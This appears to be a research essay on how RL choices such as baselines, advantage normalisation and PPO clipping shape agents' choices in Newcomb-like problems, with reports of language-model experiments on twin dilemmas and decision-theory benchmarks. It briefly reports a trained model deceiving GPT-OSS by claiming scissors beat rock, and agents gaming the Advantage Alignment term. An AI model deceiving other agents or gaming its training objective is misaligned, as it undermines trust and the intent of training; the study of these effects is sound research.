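Dividing the advantage can change the final policy when problems share parameters but favour different actions. Suppose a single parameter controls how often a model takes a second box in two kinds of problem. In Newcomb's problem, with one prediction per group, taking it gains $1,000. In the other problem, which has no predictor, taking it triggers a fine, for a net loss of $100,000. If 60% of prompts are Newcomb problems, taking the second box loses $39,400 on average for fixed box contents, so without division the model learns to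 leave it.

Group division gives the two problems updates of the same average size, because the rewards within a group take only two values in each problem. The more common problem therefore determines what the model learns, which is to take the second box in both. It pays the fine in one problem and finds the opaque box empty in the other. Batch division keeps the 1-to-100 ratio between the stakes, so the model still learns to leave the second box.

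A fixed penalty can also make the scale matter. Many training runs include a KL term that penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. Suppose this penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the frozen copy one-boxes half the time. With a rescaled gain of 0.002, the policy settles at about 45% one-boxing, where the penalty balances the gain, but with a gain of 2 it two-boxes almost every time.

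### Comparisons on ordinary tasks

Researchers have compared these methods on ordinary tasks, mostly mathematics, and not in policy-dependent environments. The results are mixed.

Hu and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems but 0.0% on the following year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. On a set of harder tasks where models could use Python, the version of REINFORCE++ that first subtracts the group average scored 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the two methods also used different KL penalties.

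*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training language models to reason, also found that subtracting the group average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. But *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared dividing within each group, dividing within smaller batches and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference in performance or growth in answer length. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO, and 0.526 in one run with standard GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by 0.015, almost as much as the better one differed from standard GRPO.

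Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantages with ones that give every correct answer the same weight. This raised a small model's average score on eight maths benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6, although its score on one of them fell by 3 points. Dr. GRPO also averaged 34.2 in the same comparison, so removing the division alone doesn't seem to produce the gain.

Division may matter more for graded rewards. In a test with such rewards, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that a model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without division. Payoffs in games are usually graded too, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from right-or-wrong maths answers to games.

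### How PPO's clipping works

PPO takes several update steps on each batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced *clipping* to stop these steps from moving the policy too far. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the importance ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the batch, A is the advantage, the clip function forces ρ into the given range, and ε is often 0.2. A sample with a positive advantage stops contributing once its action is more than 1.2 times as likely as before. A sample with a negative advantage stops contributing once its action is less than 0.8 times as likely.

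Clipping only stops a sample from pushing a probability too far in the direction set by its advantage. If other samples have moved the probability too far the opposite way, the sample still contributes to the update. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

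In the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the baseline cancels as usual. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping therefore never takes effect, even when switched on, in a run that takes only one step on each batch and always uses fresh samples.

### Why the baseline matters on later steps

On later steps, the sign of the advantage determines which samples still contribute, and the baseline helps determine that sign. Suppose a policy that one-boxes 90% of the time generates a batch, with the payoffs in the Newcomb table and separate predictions. Earlier steps on this batch have lowered one-boxing to 87% and raised two-boxing from 10% to 13%. The ratio for two-boxing is now 1.3, so clipping removes any two-boxing sample with a positive advantage. The ratio for one-boxing is 0.97, so all the one-boxing samples still contribute.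 The table shows the average next step, with positive values favouring one-boxing.

| Baseline | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.57 | +1.02 |
| 9.5 (the average reward) | −0.57 | −0.01 |
| 13.5 (the best constant baseline) | −0.57 | −0.41 |

With no baseline, every two-boxing sample has a positive advantage and drops out of the update. The remaining one-boxing samples never have negative rewards, so the update favours one-boxing. With a baseline of 13.5, the one-boxing samples have negative advantages and keep pushing the policy towards two-boxing.

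In this example, the baseline mainly affects how far the policy can move on one batch. With no baseline, many small steps on the same batch could raise two-boxing from 10% to about 12%. With a baseline of 13.5, they could raise it to 28%, where the ratio for one-boxing reaches 0.8 and clipping removes the one-boxing samples too. Each new batch resets the ratios to 1, and the first step again favours two-boxing on average.

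*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about noisy rewards. Once the ratios leave the clipping range, the average advantage no longer determines the average update. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves an upper bound on the share of samples outside the range, based on how far the policy has moved. In the Newcomb example, this bound is 46%, while the actual share is 10%, consisting of the samples that two-boxed.

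### Clipping with random rewards

Clipping can bias an update even when the rewards contain no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with random rewards, which would have no average effect without clipping. The upper clipping limit made the models' choices less random, and the lower limit made them more random. With both set at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect.

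This happens because language models are usually confident about the next token. A token with a probability of 90% can never become 1.2 times as likely, so the upper limit doesn't affect it, whereas a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. In one model that Park and colleagues examined, the most likely token had a probability of at least 70% in 88% of cases before training and in 97% after 360 steps. An untrained network, whose token probabilities are nearly equal, showed no steady trend towards more or less randomness.

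They also measured the effect with real maths rewards. Removing the upper limit raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. Its average accuracy per attempt hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%).

Researchers disagree about whether this bias teaches a model anything useful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier work that found random rewards improved Qwen models' maths scores and attributed the gains to the upper limit. Park and colleagues found that random rewards made the outputs of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models less random, although earlier work had found clear gains in accuracy only for Qwen. In Newcomb's problem, the same bias would probably favour whichever choice the model already makes most often. It would slow the drift towards two-boxing while the model still usually one-boxes, and speed it up once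 two-boxing is more common.

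## Can the baseline decide where a finite training run ends?

The proof that a baseline cancels applies to the average of one update from given parameters. A training run makes thousands of updates, and each one changes the probabilities used to draw the next sample. If an agent draws a poor action early and the update reinforces it, the agent will draw that action more often and learn less about the alternatives. Two training methods can therefore have the same average update at every policy and still produce different final policies.

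Chung and colleagues showed this for *bandits*, one-step tasks in which each action has its own fixed reward distribution. Their main results concern the *natural policy gradient*, a variant of REINFORCE that divides each update by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With two actions, that measure is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. When the policy is nearly certain to take the sampled action, the score is close to zero and an ordinary update is small, but dividing by p(1 − p) keeps the update from shrinking in this way.

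### Baselines with the same variance

The variance of an update is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*. Baselines of b* + ½ and b* − ½ therefore give updates with the same variance, and the mean update is also the same. Chung and colleagues compared such pairs on a bandit with three actions, whose fixed rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent started with an 88% chance of taking the worst action and less than a 1% chance of taking the best.

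With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 reached the best action. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did (*committal* behaviour). A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the agent keeps moving away from what it just did. Chung and colleagues call this *non-committal* behaviour, which can slow learning but makes the agent less likely to get stuck on a worse action.

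Some runs with b* also settled on the wrong action. Runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline all reached the best action, although slowly and with noisier updates. In ordinary bandits, the average reward tends to be higher than b*, because b* gives little weight to the actions the policy takes often, which after some training are usually the good ones. For a policy that mostly one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, the average reward is lower than b*, because the rare action, two-boxing, earns a higher reward.

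### Runs that end on the worse action

A simpler bandit has two actions that always pay 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, their advantages are 2 and 1, so the update reinforces even the worse action when it is sampled. Chung and colleagues ran the natural gradient 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 steps per run. As the step size increased, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

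Longer training would not fix all of these runs. Every time the agent takes the worse action, the log-odds of the better one fall by at least a fixed amount, so the better action's probability shrinks exponentially. The chance of never sampling the better action again is the product of the probabilities of taking the worse action at every later step. Those probabilities approach 1 so fast that their infinite product stays above zero.

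In this bandit, b* is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the better action. It makes every update identical, so there is no noise and learning always succeeds. Chung and colleagues proved what happens when we add a constant ε to it:

| Constant added to b* | Result with the natural gradient |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | Some runs may settle on the worse action |
| Between −1 and 1 | The policy converges to the better action |
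| 1 or more | The policy gets arbitrarily close to the better action at some point, but may not stay there |

Constants of −2 and +2 give the same variance but different guarantees.

Chung and colleagues also proved that reducing variance can do harm. In the three-action bandit, b* is about 0.57 for a policy that chooses evenly. The second-best action has a reward of 0.7, which is above b*, so sampling it makes it more likely. As it becomes more likely, b* falls towards 0.5, so its advantage stays positive and the agent has a positive probability of taking it forever. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives updates with higher variance, but only the best action has a positive advantage, so every update makes that action more likely and the policy converges to it with probability 1.

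### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) quantified this idea with the *committal rate* in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Suppose an agent samples the same action at every step, regardless of its policy. The committal rate measures how fast the policy's probability of choosing any other action shrinks. The rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like 1/t after t samples, 2 if it shrinks like 1/t², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

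An agent whose chance of trying another action falls like 1/t, a committal rate of 1, will eventually try one, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If the chance falls like 1/t², the agent may never do so, since 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … is finite. Mei and colleagues proved that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. With positive rewards and no baseline, ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 and the natural gradient has an infinite rate.

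The natural gradient converges exponentially fast when the exact gradient is available, whereas the ordinary gradient's shortfall shrinks only like 1/t. When actions are sampled, the same fast updates can make the policy settle on a wrong action. Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why popular algorithms such as PPO, which they regard as based on the natural gradient, often need several random seeds before one run succeeds.

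A suitable baseline can fix the problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's average reward lowers the natural gradient's committal rate to 1. When a policy nearly always takes one action, its average reward is almost equal to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero. The update's variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced variance can't be the reason it works.

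### Ordinary policy gradients can still be slow

Ordinary policy gradient has better long-run guarantees. Chung and colleagues proved that it finds the better of two actions with any bounded baseline if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small constant step size also works, including with more than two actions. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size when there is no baseline and no two actions have the same average reward.

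These guarantees are little help in predicting where a finite run will end. In Chung and colleagues' three-action bandit, some ordinary policy gradient runs with a committal baseline had not found the best action when training stopped, even though all three actions started out equally likely. In a small grid world with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a distant one worth 1, negative baselines made the agents converge faster, but sometimes on the nearer goal. In a larger grid world with four rooms, however, raising or lowering the minimum-variance baseline by a fixed amount made little difference to ordinary policy gradient. When the changes were scaled to the size of the advantages, the higher baselines reduced performance.

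Even a method that is certain to escape a suboptimal action can take a long time to do so. In a simulation from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, an agent using the natural gradient with the average-reward baseline started with an 88% chance of taking the second-best of 20 actions. The best action's reward was only slightly higher on average (0.97 against 0.95), and the rewards were very noisy. The agent needed about 8 million steps to switch to the best action.

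Tasks with many steps have fewer guarantees. *A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models* (2020) calculates the probability that an agent with unlimited training learns the best policy in a ten-state gambling game, and shows how it varies with the step size for three starting states. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks where the reward suddenly drops to zero past a threshold. At a low learning rate, REINFORCE without a baseline kept falling out of the high-reward region, and adding a baseline made this much rarer. At a learning rate ten times higher, the baseline didn't prevent failed runs.

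Language models show a similar pattern. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on tokens with non-negative advantages caused the most severe loss of randomness of any method tested, while training only on tokens with non-positive advantages kept randomness high. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the best results came from giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), however, argues that a few very high rewards can raise the group average so far that competent answers get negative advantages, which penalises useful exploration. A high baseline might therefore sometimes reduce variety, contrary to the pattern in small bandits.

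### A policy that one-boxes 95% of the time

The bandit theorems assume that each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the committal-rate results assume no noise at all. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor changes the rewards as the policy changes. Applying these results to Newcomb's problem is therefore an inference, which the worked examples below support for an agent with one parameter and a predictor who makes a separate draw.

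Suppose the agent one-boxes 95% of the time. The table shows the ordinary REINFORCE step for each outcome, with a step size of 1 and positive numbers favouring one-boxing.

| Outcome | Probability | No baseline | Average reward (9.75) | Baseline that knows the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, box full | 90.25% | +0.50 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| One-box, box empty | 4.75% | 0 | −0.49 | −0.01 |
| Two-box, box full | 4.75% | −14.25 | −4.99 | −4.51 |
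| Two-box, box empty | 0.25% | −4.75 | +4.51 | −4.51 |
| Average step | | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Without a baseline, about 90% of updates push the agent towards one-boxing. The average update still favours two-boxing, because the rare two-boxing samples produce much larger updates. In a typical stretch of 20 trials, 18 one-boxing trials with a full box contribute +9 in total, and a single two-boxing trial contributes about −14. With a baseline conditioned on the box's contents, every update favours two-boxing.

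Counting updates can be misleading because it ignores their size. With the average-reward baseline, about 90% of updates still push towards one-boxing, but the usual update is a fortieth as large as it was without a baseline.

What happens in a short run depends on whether the agent two-boxes at all. Each one-boxing trial with a full box makes two-boxing rarer, which makes the next one-boxing trial more likely. Without a baseline, the chance of getting through T trials with no two-boxing is roughly

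(1 + αT/2)^(−1/(10α))

where α is the step size. For 1,000 trials, this is negligible at α = 0.01, about 2% at α = 0.1 and about 50% at α = 1, which is a very large step for these payoffs. With the average-reward baseline, the chance is below one in a million at all three step sizes.

The formula tends to zero as T grows, so no run of this kind can one-box forever, but the wait for the first two-boxing can be extremely long. At α = 1, about half of the agents that get through the first 1,000 trials without two-boxing would also get through the next million. If training stopped during that wait, the agent would appear to one-box almost every time.

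In the long run, ordinary REINFORCE should still end at two-boxing. The two-action proof in *Small steps no more* relies on bounded rewards and a constant gap between the actions' average rewards. Both hold in the Newcomb table, where rewards lie between 0 and 15 and two-boxing always earns 5 more at a given p. The argument can be adapted in two steps:

1. Add up p(1 − p) over all the trials. If this total stayed finite, both the drift and the noise would die out and p would settle somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. But then p(1 − p) would stay above some positive number and the total would be infinite. So the total must grow without limit.
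2. The drift towards two-boxing is 5α times this total. The variance of the accumulated noise grows at most in proportion to the same total, so the noise itself grows more slowly than the drift, and the drift wins.

The same argument works with any bounded baseline that doesn't depend on the action. So for ordinary REINFORCE on this problem, the baseline affects how long the agent keeps one-boxing but not which policy it ends up with.

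### The natural gradient can one-box forever

With the natural gradient, the baseline can determine the final result. Suppose the agent again starts at 95% one-boxing, with a step size of 0.1. The average update lowers the log-odds of one-boxing by 0.5 per trial, whatever the baseline.

Without a baseline, each one-boxing trial with a full box raises the log-odds of one-boxing by at least 1, so the chance of two-boxing falls by a factor of nearly 3. Multiplying the chances of one-boxing across all trials shows that about 92% of runs never two-box. In most of the other 8%, the box is full on the first two-boxing trial, and the update lowers the log-odds by 30 or more, after which the agent almost never one-boxes again. These rare, large steps keep the average change in the log-odds negative, even though the log-odds rise in most runs.

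With the baseline that depends on the box's contents, every update lowers p, so the chance of two-boxing never falls below its initial 5%. The agent is therefore certain to two-box eventually, and every run ends at two-boxing. The other baseline gives the same average update, but 92% of runs with it end in permanent one-boxing.

The average-reward baseline should also prevent permanent one-boxing. When the box is full, one-boxing earns only 5(1 − p) more than the average, so the update toward one-boxing shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, and the committal rate falls to 1, as in the fixed-reward case.

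The 92% of runs that keep one-boxing converge towards a weakly ratifiable policy. A value-based learner can do the same if it stops exploring. An agent facing this predictor earns more if it doesn't know what two-boxing pays.

### Is this policy-level reasoning?

An agent that one-boxes forever and earns 10 each time appears to follow a policy-level theory. We can test that by changing the problem in ways that are relevant to such a theory, or in ways that aren't, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

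Suppose we remove the predictor and always fill the box. CDT, EDT and the policy-level theories would then all recommend two-boxing, which pays 15 instead of 10. But the natural-gradient agent that starts at 95% one-boxing gets almost the same rewards as before, nearly always 10 for one-boxing. It still one-boxes forever in about 92% of runs, so the predictor has almost no effect on its choice.

Changing the starting policy has the opposite effect. If the same agent faces the original predictor but starts at 5% one-boxing, more than 99% of runs end at two-boxing, although the best policy is the same in both cases.

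Subtracting 20 from every payoff also affects training, though it shouldn't, since it doesn't change what any theory recommends. It makes all the rewards negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat whichever action it just took and can't settle on either one.

By contrast, the model-based agents that Aryal and colleagues built one-box only if the predictor is accurate enough. A committed policy gradient agent that had started out one-boxing and been lucky would keep doing so even against a predictor who guesses at random, so its behaviour is better described as an initial tendency that training never corrected.

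Selection between runs is a stronger candidate. Because fast methods sometimes fail, Mei and colleagues recommend running several copies independently and keeping the best. If each copy faces a predictor who responds to that copy's policy, the engineer keeps a one-boxer. If the box is always full, the engineer keeps a two-boxer, provided at least one run has found that action. Like evolution strategies, this procedure responds to the predictor, although none of the individual runs does.

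Better exploration would work against one-boxing. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient finds the best action in a bandit with any bounded baseline if a separate policy chooses the samples and tries every action often enough, and the update uses importance ratios to correct for the difference between the two policies. In Newcomb's problem, the same method would keep giving the agent evidence that two-boxing yields 5 more. Fixing exploration would therefore probably make the agent two-box more reliably and lower its average reward.

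### How to check this with a simulation

A small simulation could test these inferences. It would train a one-parameter agent on the Newcomb table, with a predictor who makes a separate draw each time, and vary the following:

- the update (ordinary or natural gradient)
- the baseline (none, the average reward, the baseline that knows the box, and a pair with equal variance on either side of b*)
- the starting probability of one-boxing (5%, 50% and 95%)
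- the step size (0.01, 0.1 and 1)

Each combination would need at least 1,000 runs, since some of the predicted differences are only a few percentage points. The simulation should record each run's final policy, how often it two-boxes and when it first does so. It should also store the log-odds rather than the probability. Standard computer arithmetic rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, which would make an agent look permanently stuck even if it would eventually escape in exact arithmetic.

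A control experiment should repeat every combination with the box always full. If one-boxing is a response to the predictor, it should be much rarer in the control. Based on the calculations above, one-boxing will be about equally common in the original and control runs for the natural gradient with no baseline and a 95% start.

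## What have experiments on language models shown?

Researchers can check whether training a language model on games changes its answers to philosophical questions. They can't do this with a one-parameter simulated agent, which can drift towards two-boxing but has no views about decision theory. The August 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the most direct test on a language model.

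### Training Kimi to defect

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each presenting a one-shot twin prisoner's dilemma as something else, such as two market vendors setting prices. None contained words like "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi K2.6 reliably recognised the game. The researchers picked prompts on which the untrained model cooperated at different rates.

At each step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers scored these against each other in a round robin and updated the weights with Dr. GRPO. They trained only a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training converged after 70 steps, or 35,840 sampled answers.

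Average reward fell over the run, which one commenter took as proof that the training algorithm was broken. Someone pointed out in reply that the final policy would still do better than the original against the same opponent, and that standard algorithms improve this kind of performance.

If half the copies cooperate, defecting gains 5 in the prompts where defecting against a cooperator is rewarded with 10, and 1 in those where the reward is 2. With Dr. GRPO, the updates towards defection were therefore about five times as large for the first kind of prompt as for the second at the same cooperation rate. Standard GRPO would have weighted the two kinds roughly equally.

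After Kimi's training, the researchers asked it 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. When it named something else, it mostly chose FDT, UDT or a similar theory rather than EDT.

### Which answers changed

The second measure was DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research created it, and Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. It has two parts:

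- 407 *capability* questions have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40%.
- 130 *attitude* questions have no agreed answer. They ask, for example, whether the model recommends one-boxing.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, uses the capability questions as one of three components. The index measures reasoning on questions that people have to settle mainly by argument, because evidence is limited and verifying the answer is impractical.

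The Kimi experiment used the attitude questions, where each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, 2 had moved the other way, and 1 had moved from neither to CDT only. On net, about 32% of the EDT-only answers flipped, which implies that Kimi started with roughly 70 of them.

The researchers sorted the flipped questions by topic:

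| Type of question | EDT to CDT | CDT to EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (a game where cooperation pays only if others join in) | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract | 3 | 2 |

The predictor questions differ substantially from the training games, none of which had a predictor. But on abstract questions the net change was a single answer. The evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed comes mostly from two questions that the researchers asked many times. One was the open question about its favourite theory. In the other, they told Kimi that LessWrong users overwhelmingly favour one-boxing and asked whether, given this, it agreed more with EDT or CDT. Kimi answered "CDT" in 11.8% of samples before training and 25.4% after.

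The shift in Kimi's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the trained model answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from 0 out of 20 before training. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its reasoning on the second question suggests that it came to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. A model with a settled view would presumably have answered the two questions consistently.

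According to the statistical tests, chance variation in the answers is very unlikely to explain the main differences (the probability is about 5 in a million for the benchmark), but the tests don't account for chance variation in training. The results come from one final run, and a second run with the same settings might produce a noticeably larger or smaller shift. An earlier exploratory run gave broadly similar results, but the researchers changed its environments partway through.

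### Why would playing games change a model's philosophy?

The Kimi note's explanation is that reinforcing answers that defect also reinforces the causal arguments in them, which the model may then use elsewhere.

Commenters on the note suggested two other explanations. The first is that text about decision theory generally associates CDT with defecting, so a model that learns to defect also moves towards CDT as a label. The second draws on research into fine-tuning, where training on a narrow behaviour can act like evidence about what kind of system the model is. On this explanation, a model that keeps defecting against its copies is more likely to run on something like CDT, so its other answers shift to match.

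Kimi may also have become more selfish. A model that cares about its copy's payoff has a causal reason to cooperate, and training could have weakened that concern. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and became consistently more selfish on other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. The experiment involved no copy or predictor, and if the opponent cooperated whatever the model did, defecting would have been the best choice under every decision theory.

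Selfishness could explain some of the 14 flips on questions about prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and several parties. It explains the 7 predictor questions poorly, because in a standard Newcomb problem nobody else benefits when the agent leaves the second box. It also doesn't explain why Kimi would call CDT the correct theory. So something besides selfishness probably changed, but a few selfishness tests on the trained model would show how much of the effect is due to selfishness.

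Kimi could also have learned that its copies often answer differently, which contradicts a premise of its earlier arguments for cooperating. It could then defect while still reasoning evidentially. This would explain the change in the games, but not why it praised CDT more often.

The note's researchers think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on such direct copies of the twin dilemma. They expect the pressure towards CDT in more general multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier, though the total amount of such training could be far larger. They also think that training for the desired attitudes might easily override the effect. They propose that one team try to produce the effect with realistic training while another tests ways of preventing it, such as *inoculation prompting*. This means explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt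 so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere.

They seem right that, for the games themselves, other ways of scoring the answers would change only the speed and stability of learning. Nobody knows whether this also holds for the philosophical answers. A slower or noisier run passes through different intermediate policies and reinforces different arguments, even if it ends in the same place.

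### Greedy play in longer games

Each Kimi game lasts one move. Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games of ten rounds each, which also let them study retaliation.

The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. Each player received a payoff of 3 per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator received 0.

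In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player. Both players know all the values and state how much they want. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to their request.

The third, Trust-and-Split, has only coins, and each player's coin value is private. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their proposals. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 or 5 depending on the hand, for an average of 27.5. If they are honest and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, each averages 50.

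The training method, multi-agent GRPO, rewarded each player for its own returns. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing to greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the players learned to report their hands truthfully but still demand all the coins.

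These results fit the theory that training leaves out the effect of a policy on its copies. The relative-success bias isn't responsible, because the baseline compared separate games. But the results are weaker evidence about decision theory than the Kimi results. In a repeated game, defecting now can cause the other player to retaliate later, so CDT recommends cooperating with a player who reciprocates, at least until the last rounds. A model that always defects may have failed to learn this because its opponent was a copy that hadn't learned to retaliate either.

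In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded for the sum of both players' returns averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Greedy agents, which were trained on their own returns, got 27.5 with each other. When the two types played each other, however, the cooperators got 17.5, less than greedy agents get from one another, while the greedy agents got 50.6.

Greedily trained models also learned to exploit stronger models that weren't being trained. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters started to exploit GPT-OSS-120B (set to low reasoning effort) after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS accepted. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after roughly 150 steps.

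### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then tried *Advantage Alignment*, an existing algorithm that they adapted for language models. It assumes that the opponent is also learning and tries to make cooperation pay for both. At each turn, it reinforces the player's action by

A₁ + w · A₂

where A₁ is the player's own advantage and A₂ the opponent's. The weight w is proportional to the sum of the player's own earlier advantages in the game, with recent turns counting more. If the game has gone well for the player, w is positive and the update favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, w is negative and the update favours actions that hurt the opponent.

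With the payoffs from the twin table, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2, so the update changes the incentive to cooperate from −1 to −1 + 2w. The update reinforces cooperation when w exceeds ½. Ordinary REINFORCE sets w to 0, summing the rewards sets it to 1, and in Advantage Alignment it depends on how the game has gone so far.

The baseline does not cancel here, because it can change the sign of w. If all payoffs are positive and the player's earlier advantages are computed without a baseline, each is just a return. w is then positive even after the opponent has defected repeatedly, so the algorithm rewards helping an opponent who has behaved badly. With a baseline, the same history can make w negative. The baseline therefore determines what counts as having gone well, and so whether training favours reciprocity or unconditional generosity.

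Piche and colleagues also found that when the weight on the extra term was too large, agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. They chose the smallest weight that reliably moved training away from greedy behaviour.

The algorithm mostly worked. All the figures below are average rewards per round for Qwen agents:

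| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator against greedy | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents, and they learned to punish greed and then return to cooperation. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent to exploit it, the new agent learned to cooperate. However, the Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with an Olmo model broke down into malformed text.

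In a test that comes close to measuring what a baseline does, they removed the group baseline, which compares games that share a random seed. In Trust-and-Split, the average reward fell from 41.3 to 27.0, and the model hardly moved from its starting policy. In Split No-Comm, the change was small (111.4 to 108.3). There was no change in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no randomness for a seed to fix.

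Piche and colleagues attribute the drop in Trust-and-Split to noisier advantages. Noise may explain most of the drop, but the baseline also affects w, so this test can't show that noise explains all of it. The test also measured payoffs rather than reasoning. An agent that cooperates because its opponent would retaliate against defection is doing what CDT recommends, so the higher payoffs don't mean that Advantage Alignment produces evidential or policy-level reasoners.

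### Why do stronger models lean away from CDT?

The Kimi note reports that stronger models are less sympathetic to CDT, and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory in all 100 samples. So far, this is the opposite of what we might expect from heavily trained models if ordinary training favours acting as CDT recommends.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) tested seven models current early that year, including Kimi K2.5, on several decision problems. All seven one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that FDT recommends but CDT and standard EDT don't. DTBench can't distinguish FDT from EDT in this way because it sorts attitudes only by agreement with EDT and CDT. One of its developers said in the Kimi discussion that they would like to add updatelessness, but it isn't currently a priority. So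 when a model's DTBench score moves "towards EDT", it is safer to read this as a move away from CDT.

People have offered several explanations, which could all be partly true.

One of DTBench's developers thinks the scores show that AI companies haven't yet done much relevant training. In ordinary maths and coding tasks, nothing responds to the model's policy, so the decision theories recommend the same actions and training can't favour one over another. The Kimi result supports this explanation, because a fairly small amount of training on twin dilemmas moved the answers in the predicted direction.

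During **pretraining**, models learn about decision theory from text before any reinforcement learning. Much of the online discussion of FDT comes from people who like it, and a more capable model may follow the arguments better. One commenter expected reinforcement learning on suitable problems to push models towards CDT, but thought that some of the link between capability and EDT came from the *persona*, or character, a model adopts. Human raters who prefer one-boxing could strengthen the same tendency. This explanation fits well with the first, since pretraining would dominate as long as little later training opposed it.

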